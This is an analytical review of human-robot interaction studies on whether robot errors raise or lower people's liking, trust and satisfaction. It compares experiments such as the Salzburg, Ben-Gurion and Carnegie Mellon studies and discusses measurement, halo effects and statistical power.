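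Some errors seem to amuse people without any such help. *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild* describes teenagers who controlled robots for one another. When one pressed a key too often, the robot said "wow" four times in a row, much like the Salzburg robot stuck on "yellow", and everybody laughed. Another teenager said a robot called Blossom seemed "a little bit real" because it was hard to control. The researchers had expected that repeated errors might frustrate the group, but often the opposite happened. The study did not compare the robots with a flawless one.

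A 2025 experiment fits Mirnig's remark about feeling less inferior to technology. In *Do you like a robot that makes mistake?*, a person and a robot each estimated how many balls and rods a model contained, and both sometimes got it wrong. People judged the robot's failures more favourably when they had failed themselves than when they had succeeded. People who have just made a mistake may be glad that the robot makes them too. But the experiment compared people who failed with people who succeeded, so it doesn't show whether either would have liked an accurate robot better.

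### Where the researchers themselves draw the line

Mirnig and colleagues recommend designing robots with their likely failures in mind and not presenting them as perfect. They do not recommend that engineers add mistakes. Ideally, a robot would notice from people's reactions that something had gone wrong and try to put it right. Their advice excludes safety-critical uses, where they say robots must work without defects.

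They also don't know how serious or frequent errors can become before people lose patience, because the errors they studied were minor and unrelated to any task. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the field, notes that in the studies where errors pleased people, the errors weren't critical and the outcome mattered little to the participants, as with the LEGO tower in Salzburg. This may have affected the results.

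Most of these researchers mention novelty as a limitation. Mirnig and colleagues think some of their participants stayed patient because the technology captivated them. Salem and colleagues warn that their results apply to novices who spent a short time with one robot, and that repeated sessions might turn out differently. Matsumoto and Yasuda later said that people's affection for their robot came from short-term interaction, and called for longer studies.

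Outside the laboratory, the novelty of a robot can wear off quickly. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes people who ordered from a coffee-making robot that sometimes failed. Among those who used it more than once, 71% stopped filming it, and 43% started walking away or looking at their phones while it worked. Some still reacted when the robot got past the point where it had failed before. One person leaned in, smiled and gave it a thumbs up, and another said, "oh it worked this time".

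## The case that errors count against a robot

People may smile when a coffee-making robot fumbles a cup, but they want their coffee, and a robot that keeps failing to make it is bad at its job. John Murray, who argued for imperfect companion robots, made an exception for factories. Those who think errors count against a robot would extend his exception to most of the robots anyone would pay for. Robots deliver parcels, carry medicines around hospitals and vacuum floors, and when one fails, somebody has to wait for it or redo the job. Robots in the field often run for only a few hours between failures, so a regular user would go through this many times.

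People can be expected to see a failing robot as less competent. The stronger claim is that the robot also becomes less pleasant to deal with, and that good manners can't make up for this. If so, the extra liking that Mirnig and colleagues found in Salzburg may have depended on errors that had almost no consequences for the participants.

Engineers have traditionally tried to eliminate failures, and several experiments suggest they had good reason to. Muravyov and Cila, in *Designing with Fallibility*, describe a newer line of research that instead treats failures as opportunities to enrich a design.

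### A polite robot that brings the wrong cube

Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, tested the bolder claim directly. They ran two experiments at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev with robots that had no face and communicated through text on a screen. In one, 30 engineering students worked with a small robot arm that fetched coloured cubes, which the students then arranged in a given pattern. In the other, 29 different students had to find the letters of a three-letter Hebrew word in a maze, working with a wheeled robot that drove through its three rooms. These students could not see the robot, only a live picture from its camera.

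Each robot came in four versions: it was either polite or strict, and it either worked correctly or made errors. Every student met all four versions of one robot. After each version, they answered two questions about enjoyment, two about satisfaction and two about trust, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Kumar and colleagues based the robot arm's politeness on three rules from the linguist Robin Lakoff: don't impose, give options, and be friendly. The polite arm introduced itself on the screen, let the student press a coloured button to choose the next cube, and said thank you at the end. The strict arm displayed an instruction to arrange the cubes and brought them in its own order. It didn't greet the student, but it wasn't rude.

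When the polite arm made an error, a student might press the button for the black cube and get a red one. When the strict arm made an error, it brought the cubes in an order that did not suit the pattern. The table gives the students' median ratings.

| Version of the arm | Enjoyment | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and correct | 4.50 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Strict and correct | 3.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
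| Strict and erring | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Polite and erring | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

Participants rated the strict arm that worked correctly higher on all three measures than the polite arm that made errors (p < .0001 for each). The gap was 1.5 points for enjoyment, 2 for satisfaction and 3.75 for trust, on a scale whose ends are four points apart. Politeness did not significantly affect the ratings, whether or not the arm worked correctly.

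Some students seemed to regard the errors as bad manners. When asked which version was the least polite, 43% chose the arm that greeted and thanked them but brought the wrong cubes. 57% also called it the worst version for the task.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have raised the students' expectations, so that the errors disappointed them more, but they did not measure expectations. A simpler explanation is that the errors were worse in the polite condition, where the robot asked students what they wanted and then did something else. In the strict condition, it never asked. One student wrote that they lost confidence in the robot when they could not predict what it would do. But the difference between the two conditions with errors was not significant.

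*Understandable Robots* reports an earlier experiment with the same task and similar results. Nineteen engineering students gave the arm an average rating of 4.11 for enjoyment when it worked correctly and 2.26 when it made mistakes. Satisfaction fell from 4.28 to 2.09, and trust from 4.70 to 1.92. Politeness again made no significant difference. Some students may have taken part in both experiments, so this may not be an independent replication.

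Engineering students may care more than most people about whether a machine works. But in a pilot study that Kumar and colleagues cite, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) found that friendliness did not make up for a robot's errors among older adults either, even though they preferred a friendly robot.

### A weaker result in the maze

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, the strict, correct robot got better ratings than the polite, erring one in both experiments, but the maze results do not support this claim.

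| Version of the wheeled robot | Enjoyment | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and correct | 4.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Strict and correct | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Strict and erring | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Polite and erring | 4.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |

The polite robot that went to the wrong rooms had the same median satisfaction and trust scores as the strict robot that went to the right rooms, and its median enjoyment score was half a point higher. None of these comparisons was close to statistical significance (p = 1.0 for enjoyment and satisfaction, .92 for trust). The strict robot's median scores were the same whether or not it made errors.

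The polite robot scored significantly lower on enjoyment (p = .007), satisfaction (p = .002) and trust (p = .0003) when it went to the wrong rooms than when it went to the right ones. The maze study therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title does. Errors can spoil an otherwise very good interaction, but here people rated the polite robot that made errors no lower than a correct robot that was not polite.

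Kumar and colleagues offer two explanations for why the errors mattered so much less in the maze. The first is that the arm worked right in front of the students, where they could see every wrong cube, while the students in the maze experiment were watching a camera picture and solving a word puzzle. This seems plausible. They also suggest that people mind errors less when they can easily correct them, and give the errors in the cube task as an example. But errors did the most damage in the cube task, which contradicts this explanation.

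The errors in the maze may have done little harm. The robot had to visit all three rooms anyway, and a student who collected the letters in the wrong order can rearrange them in a few seconds, particularly if they know that the word names an animal.

### Enjoying the session and liking the robot

Kumar and colleagues present their results as contrary to those from Salzburg, but they did not measure likeability. To measure enjoyment, they asked participants whether talking with the robot was enjoyable and exciting. For satisfaction, they asked, among other things, whether the interaction was "a pleasant and satisfactory experience". These questions are about the session, and people can have a frustrating session with a robot they find endearing.

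The answers still matter because the claim was that errors make a robot less pleasant to deal with, and the satisfaction question measures almost exactly that. The results for the arm strongly support the claim.

Researchers who think that errors make robots likeable can reasonably reply that these errors spoiled the task, but that can't be the whole explanation. In Salzburg, a failed grasp had little consequence for anyone, whereas someone who needs a black cube can't use a red one. However, the robot in Bielefeld that pointed the wrong way also spoiled the task, by leading people to misplace kitchen items, and its likeability did not fall.

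The design of the experiments may matter too. Every student at Ben-Gurion could compare an arm that worked with one that didn't, whereas nobody in Salzburg met both robots. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Their robots also had no face or voice, which gave people less to like.

### Betting on a coin instead of the robot

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* reports a preregistered betting experiment in which 326 online participants started with $10 each and placed three $2 bets. Each time, they could bet that a robot arm would put a plastic bottle in the bin or bet on a coin toss. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

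After the first bet, each participant watched one of eleven videos. Five showed different failures, five showed the same failures followed by a success, and one showed a success with no failure. The participants then placed another bet. Later, everyone watched two more videos in which the robot succeeded.

On average, the score fell by 1.64 points after a video that showed only a failure and rose by 1.12 after a video that included a success. The 2.76-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001).

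The evidence that slips and lapses do more damage than mistakes is less certain. The researchers had planned three statistical tests, and correcting for the added risk of a false positive raised the p value for the differences between failures from .034 to .068. The damage also varied from one mistake to another. Putting a marker pen in a mug, which was the wrong object in the wrong place, lowered the score by 1.68 points, while throwing away a stapler lowered it by only 0.67.

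People also have to notice an error before they can hold it against the robot. When the arm threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, 42% of the people who watched thought it had succeeded. This may explain why that mistake did not lower the score.

The robot's score recovered quickly once it started to succeed, although it did not apologise or explain anything. When it failed but then finished the job in the same video, its score rose about as much as when it made no error, and the researchers found no significant difference among the six videos that included a success (p = .543). By the end, after two more successes, 95% of all participants were betting on the robot with a confidence of at least 3.

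People whose first video had shown only a failure still ended with a lower average score than everyone else (3.88 compared with 4.58, p < .001). The failure may have done lasting damage, or the difference may have arisen because these people had seen the robot succeed only twice, while the others had seen it succeed three times.

These results fit the view that people care mainly about whether the job gets done. They are weak evidence about liking, which the researchers did not measure, because a person can be very fond of a clumsy robot and still bet on the coin. Participants also saw the robot only on video, and the researchers warn that people may react differently in person. Errors might seem less serious on video because viewers don't have to deal with the consequences, but the robot also has less chance to charm them.

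### Less trusted but still obeyed

Maha Salem, who had led the Bielefeld experiment on wrong gestures, later tested a faulty robot in a much more natural setting. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), her team invited 40 people to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. The participants were supposedly visiting a friend for lunch, but only the friend's robot was home. The robot worked properly for some of them, but for others it carried out a different choice from the one they selected and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

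The robot then made four odd requests. It asked people to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it gave them the friend's password so they could log in.

People who had met the faulty robot rated it significantly less reliable and trustworthy than the other group rated the working robot, but both groups were about equally willing to do what the robot asked. Their willingness depended more on the request, for example on whether they could undo the action.

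The participants' explanations make it doubtful that this obedience shows errors do little practical harm. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, sorted the explanations into groups and found that 26 of the 40 people had just followed instructions. One of them "thought it was odd but did not question the decision". Eight people mentioned that they were in an experiment or said that they would not normally behave like this, and six expressed regret. Some participants also saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and obeying a robot because a university seems to want it does not show trust in the robot.

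Errors can make people less likely to obey a robot when they have something to lose by following it. In *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, Flook, Shrinah and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot guided people through a simulated maze under time pressure. People were less willing to follow the robot after it had been slow or had failed.

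Flook and colleagues also ran two laboratory studies, with 160 people in total and a different robot in each. In one, a robot told each person how to build a large toy car, and the researchers measured trust with questionnaires. In the other, they measured trust by the distance between the person and the robot. Overall, errors had a weak effect on trust, and the effect did not differ significantly between technical failures and errors in the robot's decisions.

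Trust fell much less here than it did among the students at Ben-Gurion with the robot arm. One reason could be that the errors made little extra work for people. Building the car took eleven instructions when the robot made no errors and twelve when it did. Flook and colleagues doubt that short laboratory sessions are a good way to measure trust. They ask whether participants filling in a questionnaire are rating the robot or the researcher who programmed it.

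### A Sprite instead of a Coke

An online survey experiment from Carnegie Mellon University comes closest to testing the whole view, including whether errors affect liking. In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010) showed 317 adults a 30-second video of one of two delivery robots, then a short illustrated story in which Chris, who has a knee injury, asks the robot for a can of Coke. The robot brings a Coke in one version and a Sprite in the others, where Chris says, "OK, good. But I wanted a Coke."

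Most participants knew very little about robotics, unlike Kumar's engineering students. They rated the service and the robot from 1 to 5. The table compares the story in which the robot brought the right drink with stories in which it brought the wrong one and did nothing to make up for it.

| Rating | Right drink | Wrong drink | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service | 4.64 | 2.32 | Yes (p < .001) |
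| Chris's satisfaction | 4.64 | 2.16 | Yes (p < .001) |
| Chris's willingness to use it again | 4.61 | 2.58 | Yes (p < .001) |
| Robot's competence | 4.01 | 3.01 | Yes (p < .001) |
| Trust in the robot | 3.81 | 2.86 | Yes (p < .001) |
| Robot's politeness | 3.81 | 3.25 | Yes (p < .001) |
| Feeling close to the robot | 3.17 | 2.80 | No (p < .10) |
| Liking the robot | 3.34 | 3.41 | No |

One wrong can of soda halved the rating of the service. It also made the robot seem less polite, much as the wrong cubes did at Ben-Gurion, although the robot said "OK" in both stories. One of the two robots had a head and a mouth, and people found it much more humanlike than the other, but the error lowered the ratings for both by about the same amount.

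The people who gave the service such poor ratings still liked the robot about as much as the people who had read about a perfect delivery.

The contrast may be partly due to the questions. Participants judged satisfaction from Chris's point of view but reported their own liking, and they had not missed out on a drink themselves. Lee and colleagues call the hypothetical story their study's most important limitation, since people might respond differently to a real robot. Researchers who believe in the benefits of errors could add that people have to see a robot fumble to find it endearing, and the story mentioned only that the can was wrong.

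Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know how a robot could limit the damage from its errors. Brooks, Begum and Yanco also studied failures together with ways of recovering from them, in *Analysis of Reactions Towards Failures and Recovery Strategies for Autonomous Robots* (2016). In some of Lee and colleagues' stories, the robot warned Chris that it might have trouble telling Coke from other sodas. After the error, it sometimes apologised, gave Chris the Sprite for free, or offered to go back and look again.

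The warning increased liking from 3.28 to 3.61 (p < .01) and trust from 2.73 to 3.01 (p < .05), but raised the service quality rating only from 2.54 to 2.62. An apology increased liking from 3.40 to 3.72 (p < .05), while the free drink and the offer to look again did not.

The free drink raised Chris's satisfaction the most, from 2.16 to 2.68, but this was still about two points below the rating for a robot that brought the right can. The apology worked best with people who wanted a good relationship with those who serve them, and the free drink with people who mostly wanted efficient service. Nothing the robot did came close to making up for the error, which supports the view that errors count against a robot.

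### Liked less, or just not liked more

A result can go against the Salzburg finding in two ways. People might like an erring robot significantly less than a flawless one, which would reverse the finding. Or the researchers might find no significant difference, either because errors have no effect or because the experiment was too imprecise to detect one.

In the survey by Lee and colleagues, the robot that brought the wrong drink scored 0.07 points higher on liking. Based on the standard errors, the true difference is likely between about −0.3 and +0.5. That range includes a modest loss as well as the 0.37-point gain found in Salzburg on a scale of the same length. The survey rules out a large drop in liking, like those it found for competence and trust, but its result is consistent with a small benefit, no effect or slight harm.

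The robot arm's errors caused a large drop in enjoyment and satisfaction, the reverse of the pratfall effect, but these ratings were of the interaction rather than the robot. Errors also significantly lowered ratings of the wheeled robot when it was polite. They made no significant difference to ratings of the strict version, but with 29 students, this is weak evidence that its errors did no harm.

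The closest evidence that errors make people like a robot less comes from Gompei and Umemuro, who found that people rated a robot as less sincere after slips of the tongue. Their sincerity factor included friendliness, so only part of what people mean by liking went down. The slips did not spoil any task, because the robot was only chatting about stews.

Findings about trust and reliability can't fill this gap. People were judging what a robot could do when they trusted it less after failures with personal consequences (Gideoni and colleagues, 2022), and when they bet on a coin after watching a robot fail to pick up a bottle. These judgements may matter more than liking to a company that wants people to keep using its robots. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, people thought Chris would be much less willing to use the robot with the wrong drink again, though they liked it as much as the one with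 the right drink.

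## The case that people like the robot and mark down its work at the same time

In the Carnegie Mellon survey, people rated a robot that brought the wrong drink a full point lower for competence than one that brought the right drink, yet they liked the two about equally. Results like this suggest that the two sides of the dispute have mostly measured different things. In Salzburg, Mirnig and colleagues asked people how much they liked the robot, while at Ben-Gurion, Kumar and colleagues asked students whether they had enjoyed the session and trusted the robot. Both teams could be right about the same person, who might like the robot but be unimpressed by its work.

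On this view, when a robot makes a mistake, people think less of its ability but like it as much as before or more. Mirnig and colleagues predicted that the faulty robot would seem both more likeable and less intelligent, but only the first prediction came true. The café presenter in Kyoto is a better example, because students who saw its mistakes found it more approachable and less competent.

### A rival that gets things wrong

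In *Errare humanum est*, Ragni, Rudenko and colleagues (2016) had people compete against a robot in a reasoning task and a memory task. The robot either made errors or made none. The researchers modelled the errors on those that occur between people. These errors affected the task itself, whereas the robot in Salzburg mostly stammered, interrupted and fumbled.

Mirnig and colleagues report that people rated the faulty robot lower than the flawless one on competence, reliability, intelligence and superiority. Yet people reported enjoying the interaction more when the robot made errors. They also did significantly worse at the tasks with the faulty robot, so their enjoyment did not indicate how well they had done.

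This is the split that the view predicts, except that Ragni and colleagues measured enjoyment of the interaction rather than liking for the robot. People can enjoy playing cards against someone they don't much like, particularly if that person keeps losing.

The robot in the experiment by Ragni and colleagues was also a rival, so its mistakes helped the person playing against it, and the extra enjoyment may have come from getting ahead. Researchers at NTNU, a Norwegian university, similarly reported that people playing an active game with a robot called Pepper found it especially satisfying when the robot missed. The robot arm at Ben-Gurion, however, was a helper, and its errors made people enjoy the session less.

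### Ten rounds against a robot arm

In *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues repeatedly asked 60 participants how much they liked a robot arm they were competing against. Each participant played ten two-minute rounds. The person and the robot both counted the Gs in strings of 20 letters and put a block in the bin with the matching number, earning a point for each correct answer.

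The researchers picked the robot's speed at random for each round, so its score ranged from about 5 to 45. Participants averaged about 20. A lottery then decided whether the participant won a prize of up to $3.80. Equal scores gave the participant a 50% chance of winning, and each point of difference moved that chance by one percentage point.

After every round, participants rated how competent the robot was, how much they liked it and how confident they felt in their own ability. The table gives the average effect of each extra point the robot scored, and the total effect over the full range of its scores.

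| Measure | Change per extra robot point | Change if the robot scored 45 instead of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's competence (1–5) | +0.039 | +1.56 |
| Liking for the robot (1–5) | −0.016 | −0.64 |
| Confidence in own ability (1–7) | −0.023 | −0.92 |
| Participant's own score | −0.043 | −1.72 |

People rated the slowest robot about a point and a half less competent than the fastest one, but they liked it almost two thirds of a point more. Both effects were statistically significant (p < .0001). The analysis compared each person's ratings across rounds, so differences between people can't explain the result.

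This is the clearest evidence that liking and perceived competence can move in opposite directions, although the robot was slow, not faulty. A slow robot doesn't give people anything to laugh at, whereas a stammering one might. The robot was also a rival, and when it scored 45 instead of 5, the participant's chance of winning fell by 40 percentage points.

The size of the prize may not have mattered much. A larger prize did not detectably reduce how much participants liked the robot (p = .375) or clearly make them work harder (p = .073). Kshirsagar and colleagues suggest that people wanted to win whatever the amount, and that they may prefer a weaker competitor. Not everyone thought of the robot as an opponent, and one participant called the arm "just a prop".

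People scored slightly higher against a slow robot, but in the experiment by Ragni and colleagues they did worse against a faulty one. A weak rival therefore doesn't always make people perform worse. In the Ragni experiment, the robot's wrong answers may have distracted people, or they may have tried less hard when nothing depended on the result.

Neither experiment quite shows that the same person likes a robot more and rates it lower. Suppose ten people watch a robot fumble. Five like it one point more, and the other five rate its competence one point lower. On average, liking rises by half a point and competence falls by half a point, even though nobody changed both ratings. Kshirsagar and colleagues also report average effects, but they have published their data, so anyone could count how many of the 60 participants liked the robot more in the rounds where they thought it less competent.

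### Five pairs of words

An error can affect these ratings differently because enjoyment is about the session, likeability is about the robot, competence is about the robot's ability, and approval is about one thing it did.

The Salzburg robot getting stuck on the word "yellow" may make the session funnier. It is also direct evidence that the robot doesn't work properly, so it should lower people's opinion of its ability. But it is weak evidence of whether the robot is friendly, because nobody thinks it got stuck out of malice. Hardly anyone who was waiting for the rest of the sentence would want the fault to happen again.

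This reasoning explains why an error might lower people's liking for a robot less than it lowers their rating of its competence, but not why they would like the robot more. For that to happen, they must find the error funny, humanlike or appealing in some other way.

The Godspeed likeability scale, which Mirnig and colleagues used, has five pairs of words, as listed in HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024):

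| Pair | What it asks about |
|---|---|
| Dislike – like | The person's overall feeling about the robot |
| Unfriendly – friendly | The robot's manner towards people |
| Unkind – kind | The robot's apparent goodwill |
| Unpleasant – pleasant | What the robot is like to be around |
| Awful – nice | The person's general impression of the robot |

None of these ratings measures whether people think the robot should repeat what it did. A person who has said "grasp!" seven times to a robot that can't close its hands properly can still honestly call it friendly, kind and nice. The "pleasant" rating is the most likely to reflect the error, since a very annoying mistake could make the robot unpleasant to be around. A high score therefore suggests that the errors didn't ruin the encounter, but not that people approved of them.

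Two pairs on the perceived intelligence scale, "irresponsible – responsible" and "foolish – sensible", are closer to a judgement of conduct. Someone might well rate a robot as foolish for telling people to throw LEGO on the floor, but the rating covers the whole session, including, in Salzburg, the twelve questions and tasks that went normally.

Two people who disagree about the robot's errors could still give it the same likeability score. One might find its interruptions funny and want them to continue, while the other might like the robot in spite of them. Mirnig and colleagues learned from interviews that some people wanted the faults fixed, which the questionnaire could not have shown.

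Even specialists can mix up these measures. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* lists the Salzburg experiment in one sentence among studies in which failures made a robot less likeable, but later correctly reports that people liked the faulty robot better.

### When the ratings move together

Treating liking and perceived ability as separate judgements makes little sense if they always rise and fall together. They fell together in *Help, Anyone?* (2016), where participants built objects with a robot in three phases and the robot malfunctioned in the second. People tended to rate the malfunctioning robot as less intelligent and less likeable, and to think it had contributed less to the task. They still considered it intelligent and likeable overall.

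But the malfunction also made people more engaged with the task, even though they liked the robot less and thought it less intelligent. Building the objects was monotonous, and having to help the robot made it more interesting at first.

The experiments so far give a mixed picture of what happens when a robot performs badly:

| Experiment | What the robot did | Liking or enjoyment | Ability or trust |
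|---|---|---|---|
| Ragni and colleagues | Made errors as a rival | Enjoyment rose | Fell |
| Kshirsagar and colleagues | Worked slowly as a rival | Liking rose | Fell |
| Kyoto café talk | Made seven mistakes while presenting | Approachability rose | Fell |
| Salzburg | Made eight errors in an interview and LEGO tasks | Liking rose | No significant change |
| Carnegie Mellon survey | Brought the wrong drink | No significant change in liking | Fell |
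| *Help, Anyone?* | Malfunctioned during a building task | Liking tended to fall | Tended to fall |
| Ben-Gurion robot arm | Brought the wrong cubes | Enjoyment fell | Trust fell |

In the first three studies, people liked the robot more or had more fun while thinking less of its ability. In two of these, the robot was competing with the person. The Kyoto talk, with 47 students and a single question for each judgement, is the only study in which people liked a robot more and rated its ability lower when they had nothing to gain from its failure. Evidence that people can like a robot just as much while rating it less competent is somewhat broader, because the Carnegie Mellon survey also supports this.

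People answering the Godspeed questionnaire may also not be distinguishing a nice robot from a lively or humanlike one. Its likeability scores have correlated with its anthropomorphism and animacy scores at between .67 and .89, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Those figures don't cover perceived intelligence, but they are a reason not to assume it is separate just because it has its own heading. According to the HRI Scale Database, the paper that introduced the questionnaire reported no test of validity and no factor analysis, which would have tested whether the items form separate groups.

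Errors can affect liking and competence ratings differently even if the two are strongly correlated. Suppose three people rate a flawless robot 2, 3 and 4 for liking, and give it the same scores for competence. The correlation is perfect. If an error then raises everyone's liking by half a point and lowers everyone's competence rating by a full point, liking becomes 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and competence becomes 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is still perfect, because the people who like the robot more still rate it as more competent, even though liking rose and competence fell.

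The more useful correlation is between the change in how much people like the robot and the change in how they rate its work. If the people who warm most to a robot after an error also mark it down least, the two judgements are probably linked. Researchers can calculate this correlation only if the same people rate the robot both with and without errors.

### The halo objection

The main objection to treating these ratings as separate is the halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone raises people's ratings of qualities they have not really judged. People who find a robot charming may also tick "competent" and "responsible" without much thought. Several scores on the questionnaire would then come largely from one feeling.

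This could explain why the faulty robot in Salzburg did not seem less intelligent. Its errors may have lowered people's opinion of its intelligence while its charm raised it again. Mirnig and colleagues instead attribute the result to the lack of a shared task, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A halo may even affect whether people follow a robot's advice. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, participants first searched for cubes with a robot that was either attentive or not, and then solved reasoning puzzles with four possible answers each. The robot recommended an answer to each puzzle. It was right about the first three, which were easy, and made plausible errors on harder ones. The researchers measured how often people followed its wrong recommendations.

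The paper's subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", states its conclusion. If attentiveness has this effect, an agreeable manner can lead people to accept a particular wrong answer, and their approval of an act depends partly on how they feel about the robot. These puzzles were hard, however, so people often couldn't tell that the robot was wrong, and a halo effect is probably strongest when people have little else to go on. In Salzburg, people could easily notice that the robot had said "yellow" too many times.

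An obvious error can also make a pleasant manner a disadvantage. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* describes an experiment by Cha and colleagues in which people thought a robot that spoke conversationally was more capable than one limited to functional speech, but less capable after an error. Weinstock and colleagues found a similar effect with computer interfaces, where an error reduced satisfaction and trust more if the interface was attractive. In both cases, the good impression seems to have raised expectations that the error disappointed.

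The halo effect is a less convincing objection to the experiments in which the ratings moved apart. A halo pulls ratings towards each other, so it would have made the gap between liking and competence in the robot-arm competition look smaller than it was. It is a bigger problem for findings that an error left one rating unchanged, since a halo could have hidden a change.

Question order could also create an artificial gap between liking and competence ratings. A person who has just given a robot a low mark for competence may feel a little mean and be generous on the next question. Kshirsagar and colleagues asked about competence before liking. Varying the order would show whether this matters.

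### Judging one act at a time

Few researchers ask people about particular things a robot did. *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) comes fairly close, as it studied a single robot with separate identities and asked participants who was to blame for the mistake in each task. Participants also rated the robot's competence, which varied by task from 3.78 for sorting to 4.82 for motivation. The data were about 14 times more likely if the task affected the ratings than if it did not. Researchers can therefore tie ratings to parts of a session instead of relying on a single score at the end.

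Blame is different from disapproval. When researchers ask people who was to blame, they already assume that something went wrong, but whether people minded is still an open question in the likeability debate.

*Social robot advisors* (Polakow, Laban and colleagues, 2022) measured what people thought of a robot's advice separately from what they thought of the robot. Two robots advised participants on a series of decisions, one reasoning logically and the other making the kinds of reasoning errors people make. Participants had to choose which robot they agreed with, and afterwards they gave the robots jobs, such as serving on a jury or tending a bar. Someone could therefore disagree with a robot's advice every time and still pick it as a bartender. But because participants had to agree with one of the robots, their choice may sometimes show only which advice they thought was less bad.

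In a decisive experiment, the same people would judge the robot, its ability and each thing it did, while the researchers varied its errors. The robot should work with the person rather than against them, and its manner should stay the same whether or not it makes errors. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* offers a simple way to keep the manner constant. People watched videos of a robot guessing which shell hid an object, and it was right either three times in four or one time in four. It said little more than "left" or "right", so that its conversation would not affect how warm it seemed.

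The timing of the questions matters too. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), participants rated a robot's intelligence and their trust in it after a first puzzle that went well, then again as it made mistakes in later puzzles. A study with the same schedule could also ask how much people like the robot and include a question about each act, such as "Should the robot do this again next time?" People should answer the question about acts for things the robot did correctly as well, to show how much approval an ordinary act receives.

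Asking participants about every error might change how they feel about the robot by reminding them of its faults. To check for this, half of them could rate only how much they like the robot and how capable it is. If their ratings matched those of the other half, the extra questions would be unlikely to have caused the result.

If errors only count against a robot, all three judgements should fall after an error. If people like a robot while disapproving of its mistakes, liking should hold steady or rise, while ability ratings fall and most people say that the robot should not repeat the error. Some people might also want the robot to repeat an error they enjoyed. They could well want it to throw LEGO on the floor again, but probably not to get stuck on "yellow" again.

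## Why the studies disagree: chance, the kind of error, the stakes and repeated exposure

In Salzburg, people liked a robot more when it made errors. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, a wrong drink made no clear difference to how much people liked the robot, and at Ben-Gurion, wrong cubes spoiled people's enjoyment. The results may differ by chance, but the studies also differed in the kind of error, how much people had to lose, and how much time they spent with the robot. Several of these factors could have contributed.

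### How much chance could explain

The 0.37-point likeability gap that Mirnig and colleagues reported in 2017 comes from 21 people who met the faulty robot and 24 who met the flawless one. The standard deviations, which measure how widely individual ratings spread around the average, were 0.49 and 0.70, or about 0.61 for the two groups combined.

Dividing the gap by the spread gives d, a common measure of effect size. Here it is 0.37 / 0.61, or about 0.6. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average person in the error group would like the robot more than nearly three quarters of the other group did.

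The standard error of the gap is √(0.49²/21 + 0.70²/24), or about 0.18 points. An approximate 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, from about 0.01 to 0.73. The data are therefore compatible with errors adding anywhere from practically nothing to almost three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

The team also tested three scales: likeability, humanlikeness and intelligence. If errors affected none of them, and the scales were independent, the chance of at least one p value below .05 would be about 14%. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .05 / 3, or about .017. The likeability result (p = .044) is above this threshold, so it is not significant after the correction.

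Defenders of the result can reply that Mirnig and colleagues hypothesized that people would find the erring robot more likeable, so they did not pick likeability out of three scales because it gave a significant result. Someone who cares only about that hypothesis needs only one test. Because the hypothesis predicts a direction, it also allows a one-sided test, which would roughly halve the p value to .022.

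This is a reasonable reply, but .022 is still above .017, and the researchers' discussion gives a reason to keep the correction. They say that both the higher liking in Salzburg and the lower intelligence ratings in the experiment by Ragni and colleagues confirm the pratfall effect. If lower intelligence ratings in Salzburg would also have counted as confirmation, the theory had more than one chance of being confirmed.

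Readers also can't tell from a published hypothesis when the researchers settled on it, which is why preregistration is useful. The team introduces its three hypotheses by saying it assumed that errors would "negatively influence" how people perceive a robot. That assumption fits the prediction about intelligence but not the one about liking.

### Why a small study tends to exaggerate

If errors made people like a robot more with a d of 0.3, half of what the Salzburg team observed, the difference in liking would be about 0.18 points. With groups of 21 and 24 people, d has to reach about 0.6 to be significant, so a study of this size would find a significant benefit only about one time in six. Those significant results would all be at least twice as large as the true effect, and on average about two and a half times as large.

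This can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. In a small study, only a large estimated effect can be significant, so if journals mostly publish significant results, readers mostly see overestimates. The Salzburg result, with a d of about 0.6, is about the smallest effect such a study could detect. That is a good reason to expect a smaller effect if the study is repeated, though it doesn't prove that the result is exaggerated.

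A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach that, a study comparing two equal groups needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people in each, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a d of 0.3, that is about 175 people per group, or 350 in total, almost eight times as many as took part in the Salzburg study.

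Even if the true effect were as large as the one observed, another study with 45 people would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it. A second team could therefore repeat the experiment perfectly, get a null result, and appear to contradict the first. The Carnegie Mellon survey may only appear to contradict the Salzburg study, since its result for liking is compatible with an equally large gain.

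Chance is a much poorer explanation for the robot arm at Ben-Gurion, where errors more than halved students' median enjoyment of the polite version.

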